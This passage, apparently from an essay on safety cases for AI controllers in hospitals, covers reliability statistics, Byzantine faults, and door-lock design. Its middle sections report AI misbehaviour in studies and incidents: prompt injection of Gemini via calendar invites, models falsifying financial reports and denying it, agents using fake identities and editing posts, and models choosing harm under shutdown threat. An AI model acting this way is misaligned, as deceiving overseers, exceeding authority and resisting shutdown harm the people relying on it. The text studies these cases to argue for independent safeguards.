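Suppose that a controller fails at random, at a constant rate of *λ* failures an hour. The chance that it gets through *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

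e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

A 35-day (840-hour) trial without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.0036 an hour, or one failure every 12 days. A controller that failed every 12 days on average would have a one in twenty chance of completing the trial without a failure.

| Time without a failure | Upper bound on failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure every |
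|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| 1 year | 0.00034 | 4 months |
| 10 years | 0.000034 | 3 years and 4 months |
| 342 years (3 million hours) | 0.000001 | 114 years |

The figure of 0.0036 failures an hour is an upper bound on the JSR controller's failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate is probably far lower, given how carefully the engineers prepared the controller, but the 35-day record does not show this.

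A hospital with 100 controllers that each exactly met a target of one dangerous failure in a million hours would still have a dangerous failure about every 14 months. Not every such failure would injure someone, so a hospital might accept a looser target for some equipment. Demonstrating that a controller met even a target a hundred times looser would take more than three years of failure-free operation.

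The same calculation applies to success rates. GPT-4o produced valid routes in 200 out of 200 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. On the largest maps alone, it succeeded in 20 out of 20, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered systems such as flight controls, whose designers may want fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate would take about 340,000 years. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write separate programs for the same task and the system follows the majority of the programs. The shortcut works only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would take about as much testing as it was meant to avoid.

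Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a record says about the future. Someone who starts with no view of the failure rate and then sees *n* hours without a failure should put the chance of another *t* failure-free hours at

*n* / (*n* + *t*)

After 35 days without a failure, the chance of another 35 failure-free days is only one half. An operator would need nine failure-free years to be 90% confident that the coming year will also be failure-free. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more optimistic, but those reasons must come from outside the test, such as from an inspection of the design.

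Running many copies at once would shorten the wait. A hundred identical controllers would accumulate 3 million hours in about three and a half years. Software has this advantage over people, and a vendor with a large installed base could use it. But the hours can be added together only if the copies run the same model on similar equipment and do not all face the same problem at once. A heatwave, for example, reaches every building in a city on the same afternoon, as it reached both London data centres.

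### When the conditions, the equipment or the model change

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future operating conditions will resemble past ones. Suppose a ward's ventilation meets extreme heat for 10 hours in a typical year. A year without a failure then includes only 10 hours of extreme heat, so the upper bound on the failure rate in those conditions is 3/10 per hour, or about one failure every three hours. The other 8,750 hours help only if the controller behaves in extreme heat much as it does on ordinary days, which is what the operator wants to find out.

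The 35-day trial ran in January and February, so it had snow but no summer heat. The later months included summer, though only one year of it. Luo and colleagues ran their trials between seasons to get a good range of temperatures. The learned controller saved the least energy when the weather was hot and demand was high, possibly because equipment near its maximum output leaves little to optimise. In the weather that caused trouble at the London hospitals, a learned controller would therefore save the least energy and have the shortest operating record.

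Equipment changes too. Scale and dirt gradually make a chiller less efficient, and a cleaning suddenly restores it. Sensors drift until a technician recalibrates them. Engineers use the term "model drift" for the growing mismatch between a trained model and the plant it controls. In one of the two buildings, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The controller learned to correct for this and set the chiller to 47 °F to get water at the permitted 45 °F, which saved energy. But if a technician had then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have produced water at 47 °F, above the limit, until the controller adapted or the written rules took over.

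Retraining counters drift, but it also shortens each version's operating record. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so each version ran for at most one day. Twenty-four hours without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/24 per hour, or one failure every eight hours. That is too pessimistic, because Tuesday's model is much like Monday's and Monday's record is some evidence about it. How much weight to give that record is a matter of judgement that the formula doesn't cover. The JSR model's record was easier to carry forward because only the plant was modified, and the model stayed the same. One successful restart after those modifications is encouraging evidence that the model is robust, but it doesn't prove that the model will cope with the next one.

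Updates are a bigger concern with language models, because an operator who rents one over the internet may not decide when it changes. A newer model is not always better at a particular job. In the simulated heater test, GPT-4o had a larger average error than the older GPT-3.5 (0.82 degrees against 0.62), although it produced smoother commands. Large errors may also be rare but not negligible. Du and Chan allow for this in their mathematics, and a short run of small errors is weak evidence against it.

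### Whether people meet the same standard

Hospitals have never required 3 million hours (342 years) of flawless service from a night engineer, and most conventional software has not been tested for that long either. In the two buildings, control by written rules exceeded the limits about as often as the AI did. Human operators also have little practice with rare faults, and Vyas and Mercangöz point out that operators must respond to these faults under time pressure, often during a flood of alarms. If a learned controller does better than tired staff on ordinary nights and no worse on bad ones, refusing it because it lacks an impossible proof could leave patients less safe.

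This reply is right to reject a double standard. A hospital should not require a controller to fail only once in a million hours if it would give a person the same job without asking for any figure. But well-designed plants do not rely on a controller or a person alone to be that reliable. They combine components, each of which must meet a testable standard.

For example, suppose a controller sends a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and a separate shutdown system fails to stop one such command in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in

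10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 hours

Ten identical controllers could demonstrate the first figure in about four months of failure-free operation, at least for the conditions they met. Demonstrating the second would take about 300 successful shutdown tests. Together, these results would make it practical to demonstrate the target that would have taken 342 years for a controller alone, provided that the shutdown is independent of the controller. Safety instrumented systems are designed to provide this kind of independent protection.

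A safety case must therefore show that whichever component safety depends on is reliable. At JSR, interlocks and an emergency shutdown remained in place to prevent an accident if the AI made a mistake. At Google, the local control system could reject the AI's commands. Both companies' records are good evidence that a learned controller can save energy with such protections in place, and an operator who copies the whole arrangement can rely on them to that extent, but they are weak evidence for an operator who wants to use the controller without the protections.

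In the isolation room, fixed wiring could stop the supply fan whenever the extract fan failed. An engineer could test that wiring 300 times over its working life, spacing the tests out so that they would also catch corrosion and worn contacts. If the hospital removed the wiring and relied on the AI system to keep the pressure right, the AI system would have to meet the one-in-a-million target alone. A year without a failure would provide about a third of one per cent of the hours needed to show that it met that target.

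## The assumption that the controller acts in good faith

The 3/*n* rule treats a controller's failures as accidents that arrive at a steady rate, but some failures are caused deliberately. Suppose an LLM agent runs a ward's ventilation well until somebody hides an instruction in a maintenance order, and the agent carries it out. The agent has no failure rate in the ordinary sense, because whoever writes the order decides when it fails. A year of good service is therefore evidence only about years in which nobody attempts this kind of attack.

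The argument's third premise is that nobody can assume a controller pursues its operator's purposes, reports truthfully and serves no one else. People easily confuse this good faith with competence, the ability to do the job, and with reliability, doing it every time. In the isolation room, a controller that cannot work out which flap to close lacks competence. One that closes the right flap but freezes twice a year lacks reliability. One that cuts the airflow from twelve air changes an hour to two and records twelve lacks good faith, however skilled it is. More training usually improves competence and reliability, but it may do little for good faith, because a more capable controller also has more ways to hide a bad result from the people who check it.

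### Random, built-in and arbitrary faults

Engineers decide what a system must survive by choosing a fault model, which describes how its parts can go wrong. In the mildest common model, parts fail at random. A bearing wears out or a relay sticks, and a spare helps because two relays rarely stick in the same hour.

A design error is present in every copy of the controller, including spares. If a programmer made the controller treat a missing measurement as zero, it will do so in every room. But the error tends to recur under the same conditions, so testers have some chance of finding it.

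The broadest fault model allows a faulty part to do anything, including sending false reports and sending different reports to different receivers. These are called Byzantine faults, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which generals around a besieged city must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors.

One faulty computer can make two working ones take opposite actions. Suppose computer A decides whether a fan should run and sends its decision to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. B receives "run" from A, but C reports that A said "stop". Either A sent conflicting messages or C is misreporting, and B can't tell which because it receives the same two messages either way. If C is faulty, B should follow A, so B needs a rule to follow A whenever the messages conflict. C needs the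 same rule in case B is faulty. But if A is the faulty one, this rule makes B run the fan and C stop it.

A fourth computer solves the problem. The three receivers compare what they heard and follow the majority, so one faulty part can no longer divide the others. In general, a group that must tolerate *m* such faults needs at least

*n* = 3*m* + 1

members, unless the messages carry signatures that a faulty member can't forge.

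Byzantine faults can occur without malice. For example, a worn contact can produce a voltage halfway between "on" and "off", which one computer reads as on and another as off. Engineers plan for Byzantine faults because they cannot list every way a part might give the others wrong information, and a design that tolerates arbitrary behaviour also handles the cases they did not foresee.

The formula works only while no more than *m* members are faulty at once. If four copies of one language model read the same planted instruction, they may all follow it, and then the majority is wrong. Butler and Finelli's objection to majority voting among separately written programs applies more strongly to copies of a single model.

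### What a designer has to ask instead

A designer who assumes good faith can weigh each possible mistake by its probability. If *c* is a command that the equipment accepts, *p*(*c*) the chance that the controller sends it by mistake and *h*(*c*) the harm it would do, the quantity to keep small is the expected harm:

Σ *p*(*c*) × *h*(*c*)

Without good faith, nobody knows *p*(*c*). It could be close to 1 for the most harmful command of all, if an outsider is choosing the commands. The designer then has to keep a different quantity small:

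max *h*(*c*)

If the controller may not act in good faith, the relevant measure is the harm from the worst available command, not the sum of the harms from possible mistakes weighted by their probability. The French freezers show how much the two can differ. An engineer listing likely mistakes for a freezer that should stay at −22 °C might include −12 °C, or 22 °C from a missed minus sign. Nobody mistypes 150 °C, so it would get a probability near zero and add almost nothing to the sum, even though it comes first on a list of the worst commands.

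The calculation for combined safeguards also depends on this assumption. In the earlier example, the controller sent a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the shutdown system missed one in 100, so one got through every million hours. The one-in-100 figure must be the probability that the shutdown fails when the controller has sent a dangerous command. For random faults, this is close to the shutdown's ordinary failure rate. But if the controller can raise the shutdown's threshold first, the probability may be close to 1, and a dangerous command would get through about once in 10,000 hours, or every 14 months.

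Finally, the designer can't rely on the controller's own status reports. A log that shows twelve air changes an hour and normal pressure is evidence about the room only if the controller reports truthfully. A separate pressure gauge beside the isolation-room door costs little and shows whether the pressure is normal. Operating records have the same problem, because the 3/*n* rule counts hours without a failure, and someone has to notice the failures. If the controller writes the only record, a reviewer can't distinguish a false entry from an hour without a failure.

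A hospital doesn't need to suspect every device of acting in bad faith, which would take a lot of work. A thermostat, for instance, can't write a misleading report. Where the stakes justify it, hospitals already check even honest staff, for example by having two people count the controlled drugs together.

### When the controller follows someone else's instructions

A controller most plainly fails to act in good faith when it follows an outsider's instructions. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested this on Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a user's email and calendar and operate devices in the home. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, where the assistant found them when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up.

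The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, all on their own accounts. In three of them, the assistant opened the windows, turned on the boiler and switched the lights in a flat. In others, it streamed video of the user or passed emails to an outsider. An attacker needed to know only the user's email address.

The researchers rated each attack by combining its likelihood with its impact, using a scheme adapted from a car cybersecurity standard. They put 73% of the threats at high or critical risk, but 10 of the 14 individual ratings they list are that high, which is 71%. The ratings also need some care because an attack's impact score was the highest of its scores for money, disruption, safety and privacy. Opening the windows was rated critical because somebody could photograph the resident. Its safety score was "severe", since a burglar could climb in, while attacks on the boiler and lights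 scored only "moderate" for safety. None of the physical attacks reached the top safety grade, which the researchers reserved for threats to life.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by adding requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that detects planted instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a product in use. The researchers estimated, by rescoring how likely each attack would be, that a set of defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

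The attacks as demonstrated are therefore old, and Google says it has dealt with them, but the same route could work in a hospital. The people who warmed the French freezers had to take control of the refrigeration controllers. Here, the attacker never touched the boiler or its network. The assistant operated the boiler competently, using permissions its owner had given it. An agent that reads a hospital's maintenance orders and can change setpoints also takes in outside text and has the authority to act. Google's confirmation requests let a person check an action before the device carries it out, which helps as far as that person can judge the request.

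### When the score and the purpose come apart

A controller can also fail to pursue its operator's purpose even when it serves no one else. Engineers train a learned controller on a score, and operators often give an agent targets. The score is a proxy for what they want. In the isolation room the proxy was energy use, so cutting the airflow looked like a success.

Searching for the best score makes this worse. Let *V* be the true merit of a setting and *E* the error in the measure, so that the controller sees

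*S* = *V* + *E*

If *V* and *E* are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally widely, then on average half of the winning option's lead is error. The average error grows with the number of options, from about 1.1 standard deviations for the best of ten to about 3.1 for the best of 100,000. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested generated up to 100,000 combinations every five minutes. A search on that scale tends to find the options whose value the measure most overstates, so the limits and the caution about uncertain predictions were essential to the design.

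That controller's correction for a chiller thermometer that read 2 °F too high was harmless because the permitted range applied to a different sensor. If the limit had depended on the faulty thermometer, and the thermometer had read 2 °F too low, the controller could have kept a perfect score with water 2 °F too warm, a kind of failure that doesn't require a language model.

Language models might also make false reports. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models manage a simulated company's accounts. Each model read the raw figures, calculated the year's result and reported it to the board, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times per model. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. The researchers told each model that continued losses would lead to its dismissal and that its work might not be fully monitored.

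All 40 reports for the profitable years were correct. In the first loss-making year, 7 of 20 reports showed a false profit, rising to 10 of 20 in the second year and 14 of 20 in the third. The models also overwrote the raw data 23 times over those three years. When the researchers asked about the changes, three of the four models denied making them, even after seeing the evidence. Adding a simple warning to the instructions had little effect.

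The setting was artificial, and the threat of dismissal makes it hard to say how often a model would do this unprompted. But the model reported correctly in profitable years, which rules out incompetence as an explanation. The board wanted an accurate account, but the model's position depended on the profit it reported. The experiment also shows why a normal-looking log is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If a building controller overwrote its pressure readings in this way, an engineer investigating an infection would see only normal readings for that night.

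### When the controller goes beyond its authority

In the third kind of case, the controller does pursue the task it was given, but by means that nobody authorised. An agent asked to bring a ward to 21 °C by six in the morning might find that a flow limit prevents this, find a technician's password in a manual, and use it to remove the limit so that the ward is warm on time.

The best public evidence comes from hacking tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in the summer of 2026. AI agents had to find a piece of protected data on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted outside the test against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

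In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The agent also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read them, so prompt injection can come from AI agents as well as people.

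The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep their limits, but some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

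Accounts differ on how clear the boundary was. AISI says it had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, OpenAI says both of its model's actions used the internet in ways the instructions forbade. AISI's account implies that a hospital would have to list everything an agent must not do, which nobody can complete, while OpenAI's implies that the agent may break the rules it is given.

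These numbers do not give a rate for other settings. If the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, the other nine runs were among Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five. But most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This matters for designs that rely on several copies of a model to check one another, because the calculations behind voting assume that the copies do not help each other fail.

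Anthropic's own review found a much lower rate. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems, or about one in 47,000. However, these runs were supposed to take place in sealed environments, and the three incidents happened because a contractor had set up one of those environments incorrectly. The low rate may mostly reflect how rarely a model had the opportunity.

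OpenAI found similar behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. It confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model. Astra had sometimes gone ahead without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was also more likely than its predecessor to misreport what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The press accounts give no figures, so an outsider can't tell how large the problem was, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have given up a planned product over a trivial fault.

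According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. This may explain why the problem is hard to remove. An operator wants an agent that keeps trying when its first approach fails, but the agent could then try something the operator would have forbidden.

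According to the same article, an agent that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot on 20 September, although the agent was supposed to work offline. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later. AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and then stopped every run in less than an hour. Both responses came in time because the agents could act only on computers. The sealed server room could reach 40 °C in ten minutes, which is less time than the OpenAI alert took. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned after the AISI tests that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

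### Models under threat of shutdown

Several research groups have studied whether language models will harm others to keep themselves running. People often cite their results in arguments about AI control, but the results are weaker evidence than the papers' titles suggest.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a simulated grid where every step uses energy and an agent that runs out dies. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source on the grid. An agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. The instructions did not tell the agents to survive, but they explained death and listed killing among the available actions.

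GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. After the researchers added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have gone from five attacks in six trials to one in six. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that wide in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the finding is suggestive at best.

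In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure, either along a safe path or through a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both conditions. If a controller's task is ventilating a hospital ward, abandoning that task can be as dangerous as an attack. But the models behaved too differently to support a conclusion about survival that covers language models in general.

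*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested a scenario closer to physical infrastructure. Four copies of a model had to get through 13 turns, each of which used one unit of power. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid for 10 units at a time. The instructions said that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that tapping it did direct harm to people. Across 570 runs with 11 models, the number of times the four agents tapped the grid ranged from almost none to 36 in one simulation.

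Scarcity made the behaviour worse in nearly half the models. However, the highest counts also occurred in runs where the agents already had enough power to survive. Self-preservation can't explain those cases, in which the agents failed to act in good faith by taking a forbidden resource they did not need.

Lu and colleagues ran the largest test, with 20 models and 1,000 written dilemmas. Each dilemma offered a safe choice that might lead to the model's shutdown and a risky choice that protected the model but harmed society. The researchers asked for two answers, a "superficial thought" that users would see and an "inner thought" that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones.

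That contrast is large, but the instructions asked for a hidden thought, which invited the model to write one that differed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish what a model really thinks. When they asked three smaller models for a single answer instead of two, risky choices became much rarer. They became more common again when an added paragraph stressed that the mission was important and that a shut-down agent was useless.

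| Study | Model | Change in wording | Harmful choices before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | GPT-4o | One sentence calls it a game | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | 50% | 0% |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | 50% | 50% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Asks for a hidden answer as well as a public one | 4.1% | 45.9% |
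| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Same | 8.2% | 25.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Adds the paragraph about the mission | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Same | 8.2% | 46.4% |

The table supports a modest reading of the results, in which the model continues whatever story the instructions suggest. Masumori and Ikegami think the results show "genuine survival instincts", but one sentence can stop the behavior in one model and leave it unchanged in another, which makes it hard to call the behavior an instinct.

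Even the modest reading is not reassuring, because the paragraph that raised Qwen3-8B's harmful choices more than fivefold contains no mention of harming anyone. It resembles what a manager might write to an employee. A facilities team could easily tell an agent that keeping the ward running matters above everything and that the hospital will replace it if it misses its targets. The models tested are older and often small, and newer ones may be steadier. But if a controller's behavior depends on wording that nobody thought of as a safety setting, tests with one set of instructions are weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

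### Contrived tests, digital incidents and motives

One objection to all this evidence is that it comes from contrived tests. Researchers told models that they would die, switched off filters and set tasks that seemed impossible. AISI itself urges caution and, in August 2026, saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. None of the cases above involves a deployed AI controller deliberately injuring someone.

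This is a good reason not to claim that AI controllers are likely to turn on patients. The third premise is only that a designer may not assume good faith, which holds if capable models sometimes depart from it under conditions that nobody can exclude. Some of AISI's conditions are ordinary in a hospital. Equipment breaks, so an agent will sometimes receive a target that it cannot meet by permitted means. Staff write unclear instructions. The missing filters are less typical, but those filters detect hacking and would not necessarily stop a valid command to slow a fan. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra while deciding whether to sell it.

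The defence that an agent "only thought it was a test" is also problematic. In the three incidents that Anthropic found, the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Help Net Security reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would amount to a real attack, then went back to treating the situation as a simulation. An internal research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. In the AISI case, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI sees "apparent awareness" of a real target, whereas AISI says that it cannot yet be certain. Whether an agent knows its target is real matters less for the safety of a building, because engineers often train controllers in simulators that imitate the plant as closely as possible, and a controller that mistakes a real ward for another simulation could do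 as much damage as one that knows the ward is real.

A second objection is that the agents in the 2026 incidents wrote code and sent messages but did not operate physical equipment. There is less evidence for physical equipment, but some exists. The Gemini assistant moved real windows, and Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that he and his colleagues used text alone to lead AI-driven robots into hazardous acts. He calls for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right. An agent also sends commands to a boiler in much the same way as it sends requests to a website, through software tools.

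The objection is a good reason not to apply the premise equally to every controller. The agents in the AISI tests had a computer, the internet and days to work in. The learned controller on the Japanese distillation column had numerical readings and, by Yokogawa's account, control of two valves. It reads no text, so nobody can persuade it by email, and it has no means of inventing an identity or editing a log. It could still exploit a flaw in its score. Good faith matters less for such a controller because the worst command available to it is easy to find, but matters more with each tool or source of text that an operator adds.

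The third objection, a philosophical one, is that a model has no motives and so cannot act in bad faith. That may be true, but good faith is defined here by behaviour, so the premise does not depend on the model having motives. The worn contact had none either, and in the Gemini attacks the motive was the attacker's. Lu and colleagues similarly study how models' behaviour varies without taking a position on whether models have personalities.

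If the objection is right and a model has no motives, there is also less reason to trust it. A hospital relies on its night engineer partly because it understands his motives. He doesn't want to hurt anyone, he would lose his job and perhaps his liberty if he did, and he would be ashamed to falsify a log. These motives still apply on nights when nobody is checking. With a model, the hospital would have only the model's observed behaviour to go on, with all the limits of a good operating record.

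## When there is no single safe state: doors and locks

A designer who cannot assume that the controller acts in good faith will want a way to switch it off. This works for much equipment, because without power the equipment settles into a safe state, meaning it endangers no one. A portable heater, for example, cools down. A door may have no safe state, because it can trap a nurse in a fire if it is locked and let a confused patient walk into traffic if it is unlocked.

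### Two locks that fail in opposite directions

A magnetic lock has an electromagnet on the door frame that holds a steel plate on the door while current flows. It is fail-safe, meaning that it unlocks when power or control is lost. An electric strike is a metal catch in the frame that holds the door's latch. In the usual version, current frees the catch so that somebody with a badge can open the door from outside. Without current the catch stays in place, so the lock is fail-secure.

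*Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets*, a 2020 technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, applies both terms only to the outside of the door. On the inside, a door with an electric strike normally has a lever or push bar that pulls the latch back mechanically. This works whether the strike fails locked or unlocked, according to Locksmith Ledger's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure*. A magnetic lock has no latch, so a person inside can leave only when something cuts the current, such as a motion sensor, a button or the fire alarm.

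| What goes wrong | Magnetic lock | Fail-secure strike with an inside lever |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails | Opens from both sides | Shut from outside; the lever opens it from inside |
| Controller wrongly keeps it locked | Shut from both sides until something else cuts the current | Shut from outside; the lever opens it from inside |
| Controller wrongly unlocks it | Opens from both sides | Opens from both sides |

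For a person inside, the fail-safe lock is therefore the more dangerous of the two if the controller sends a bad command. It unlocks when it loses power, but a bad command can keep it locked while the power is on. For locks released by a motion sensor, the International Building Code, a model code that many US states and cities adopt, addresses this by requiring a button near the door that cuts power to the lock directly, independently of the other electronics.

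Fail-operational equipment, such as the fans in an isolation room, keeps working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. A door system can be fail-operational if a battery keeps the badge readers and locks running through a power cut, but then a power cut no longer opens the magnetic lock. iDigHardware's *Decoded delayed egress locks* (2026), a trade guide to the US codes, advises against giving locks a separate battery and recommends a standby supply shared with the fire alarm, so that the locks and alarm work or fail together.

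### What switching off leaves undone

Stopping an AI system that runs the doors may leave every lock as the last command set it. Disconnecting the network leaves each door controller to follow its stored rules, if it has any. Cutting the power releases magnetic locks but locks fail-secure doors from the outside, so a rescue team would need a key.

People may need a door to open most urgently when the system behind it has failed, as Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows. During routine maintenance, a command disconnected the company's data centres from one another and from the internet for about six hours. Press reports said that some employees could not enter buildings because their badges had stopped working. Santosh Janardhan, then head of infrastructure, wrote in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) that the data centres were designed to be hard to enter, and that getting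 engineers on site and working on the equipment took extra time. No AI was involved, and the public accounts mention no injuries.

If a designer has to choose one default for a door, unlocking it on a power failure is better when

*p*(trapped) × *h*(trapped) > *p*(released) × *h*(released)

As in the earlier sum of expected harm, *p* is the chance of each outcome and *h* is the harm it would do. Here *p* must be estimated for a night when the power has failed. Fires burn through cables, so a fire is much more likely during a power failure than at other times, which favours unlocking. But a burglar can also cut a cable on purpose, and records of past power cuts don't show how likely that is. In many buildings it is better to avoid the choice by treating the two sides of the door separately, as the lever does.

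### Four doors

| Door | Who is in danger if it opens wrongly | Who is in danger if it stays shut wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Fire exit | A patient who wanders off; people beyond the door if it lets smoke through | Everyone inside during a fire |
| Secure psychiatric ward | A patient at risk of self-harm; occasionally people outside | Patients, staff and visitors during a fire |
| High-containment laboratory | People outside, from an escaped pathogen; anyone who walks in unprotected | A researcher inside who is injured or caught in a fire |
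| Medicine store | Anyone who takes or is given a stolen drug | A patient elsewhere who urgently needs a drug |

Under the model codes, as iDigHardware summarises them, occupants must be able to leave through a fire exit with one releasing motion and without a key, a tool, or special knowledge or effort. Where a code requires a push bar across the door, nothing may stop the bar from releasing the latch. *Understanding Code Requirements for Panic Hardware*, a guide from the lock maker Von Duprin, lists only three exceptions: magnetic locks released by a sensor or by a switch in the bar, delayed-egress locks, and controlled-egress locks.

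Even this door must stay latched in a fire, because the pressure of the fire can otherwise push it open and let smoke into the stairs. Latching doesn't lock the door, since the lever still releases the latch. People who meet smoke on the way down may need to leave the stairs at another floor. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explains that where a stair door is meant to let people back in, the lock must be fail-safe on the stair side, but that a fire-rated stair door can't have a fail-safe strike. Such a strike would release the latch as well as the lock, and the door has to stay latched when it unlocks.

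On a secure psychiatric ward, the codes permit controlled-egress locks, which don't allow free exit in normal use. Locksmith Ledger's *Model Code Comparison* says that staff or an emergency override opens them in an evacuation. In most healthcare settings, these locks must also release when the power fails, but the International Building Code exempts areas where patients need containment as part of psychiatric treatment. A power cut therefore need not unlock the doors in those areas, and patients then depend on staff who carry the means to unlock them.

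NIH requires doors to biocontainment and animal research areas on its own sites to be fail-secure "while meeting egress requirements", so when the power fails, outsiders can't get in but researchers can still leave. NIH assesses specialised laboratories individually, and acknowledges that some high-security doors stay locked even from the inside until somebody scans a badge.

Exit matters least for the medicine store, because the person endangered by a locked door is usually outside the room. All Security Equipment's vendor guide *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure Locks* lists drug storage among common uses of fail-secure locks, which is evidence of trade practice, not of a legal rule. If the badge reader fails, a nurse needs another way in, such as a key. The ordinary exit rules still apply to anyone who works inside.

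### Fifteen pounds for three seconds

A delayed-egress lock is a compromise between a fire exit and the locked door of a secure ward. Hospitals use it where a patient might wander off, and shops use it against theft. When someone pushes on the door, an alarm sounds and the lock releases after a delay.

The US model codes set tight limits on this compromise, according to iDigHardware. The countdown must start after a push of at most 15 pounds (67 newtons, about the weight of 7 kg) for at most three seconds. The lock must then release within 15 seconds, or 30 if the local authority approves. A sign must explain this, and after a release the lock stays open until somebody resets it by hand. If the power fails or the sprinklers or fire alarm system activate, the door must open without delay.

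A nurse walking briskly can cover about 25 metres in fifteen seconds, so the delay helps only if someone is that close and hears the alarm. A person fleeing smoke waits at most 18 seconds, including the time spent pushing. Because delays at successive doors add up, the International Building Code allows only one delayed lock on most escape routes. In hospitals and similar institutions it allows two, with a combined delay of at most 30 seconds. The rival codes of the National Fire Protection Association set no such limit for most types of building.

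The countdown also helps when nothing has detected the fire yet. In a building with sprinklers but few smoke detectors, a person may reach the door before any sprinkler has opened, but the door will still release after 15 seconds.

But a countdown needs working electronics, and software may be able to change it. If an AI system could set the delay to ten minutes, or restart the countdown each time it ran out, the 15-second limit would not protect anyone. The timer should therefore be built into the lock's own circuit, with a maximum that no network message can raise. The AI could still be allowed to end a delay early.

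### Cars whose doors need a battery

Building codes reflect long experience with fires, whereas electric car door latches are recent. Carmakers have used them to replace mechanical handles on millions of cars, and regulators have had to deal with the consequences of power failures. No AI system was involved, but the cases show how a mechanical override can exist and still not help.

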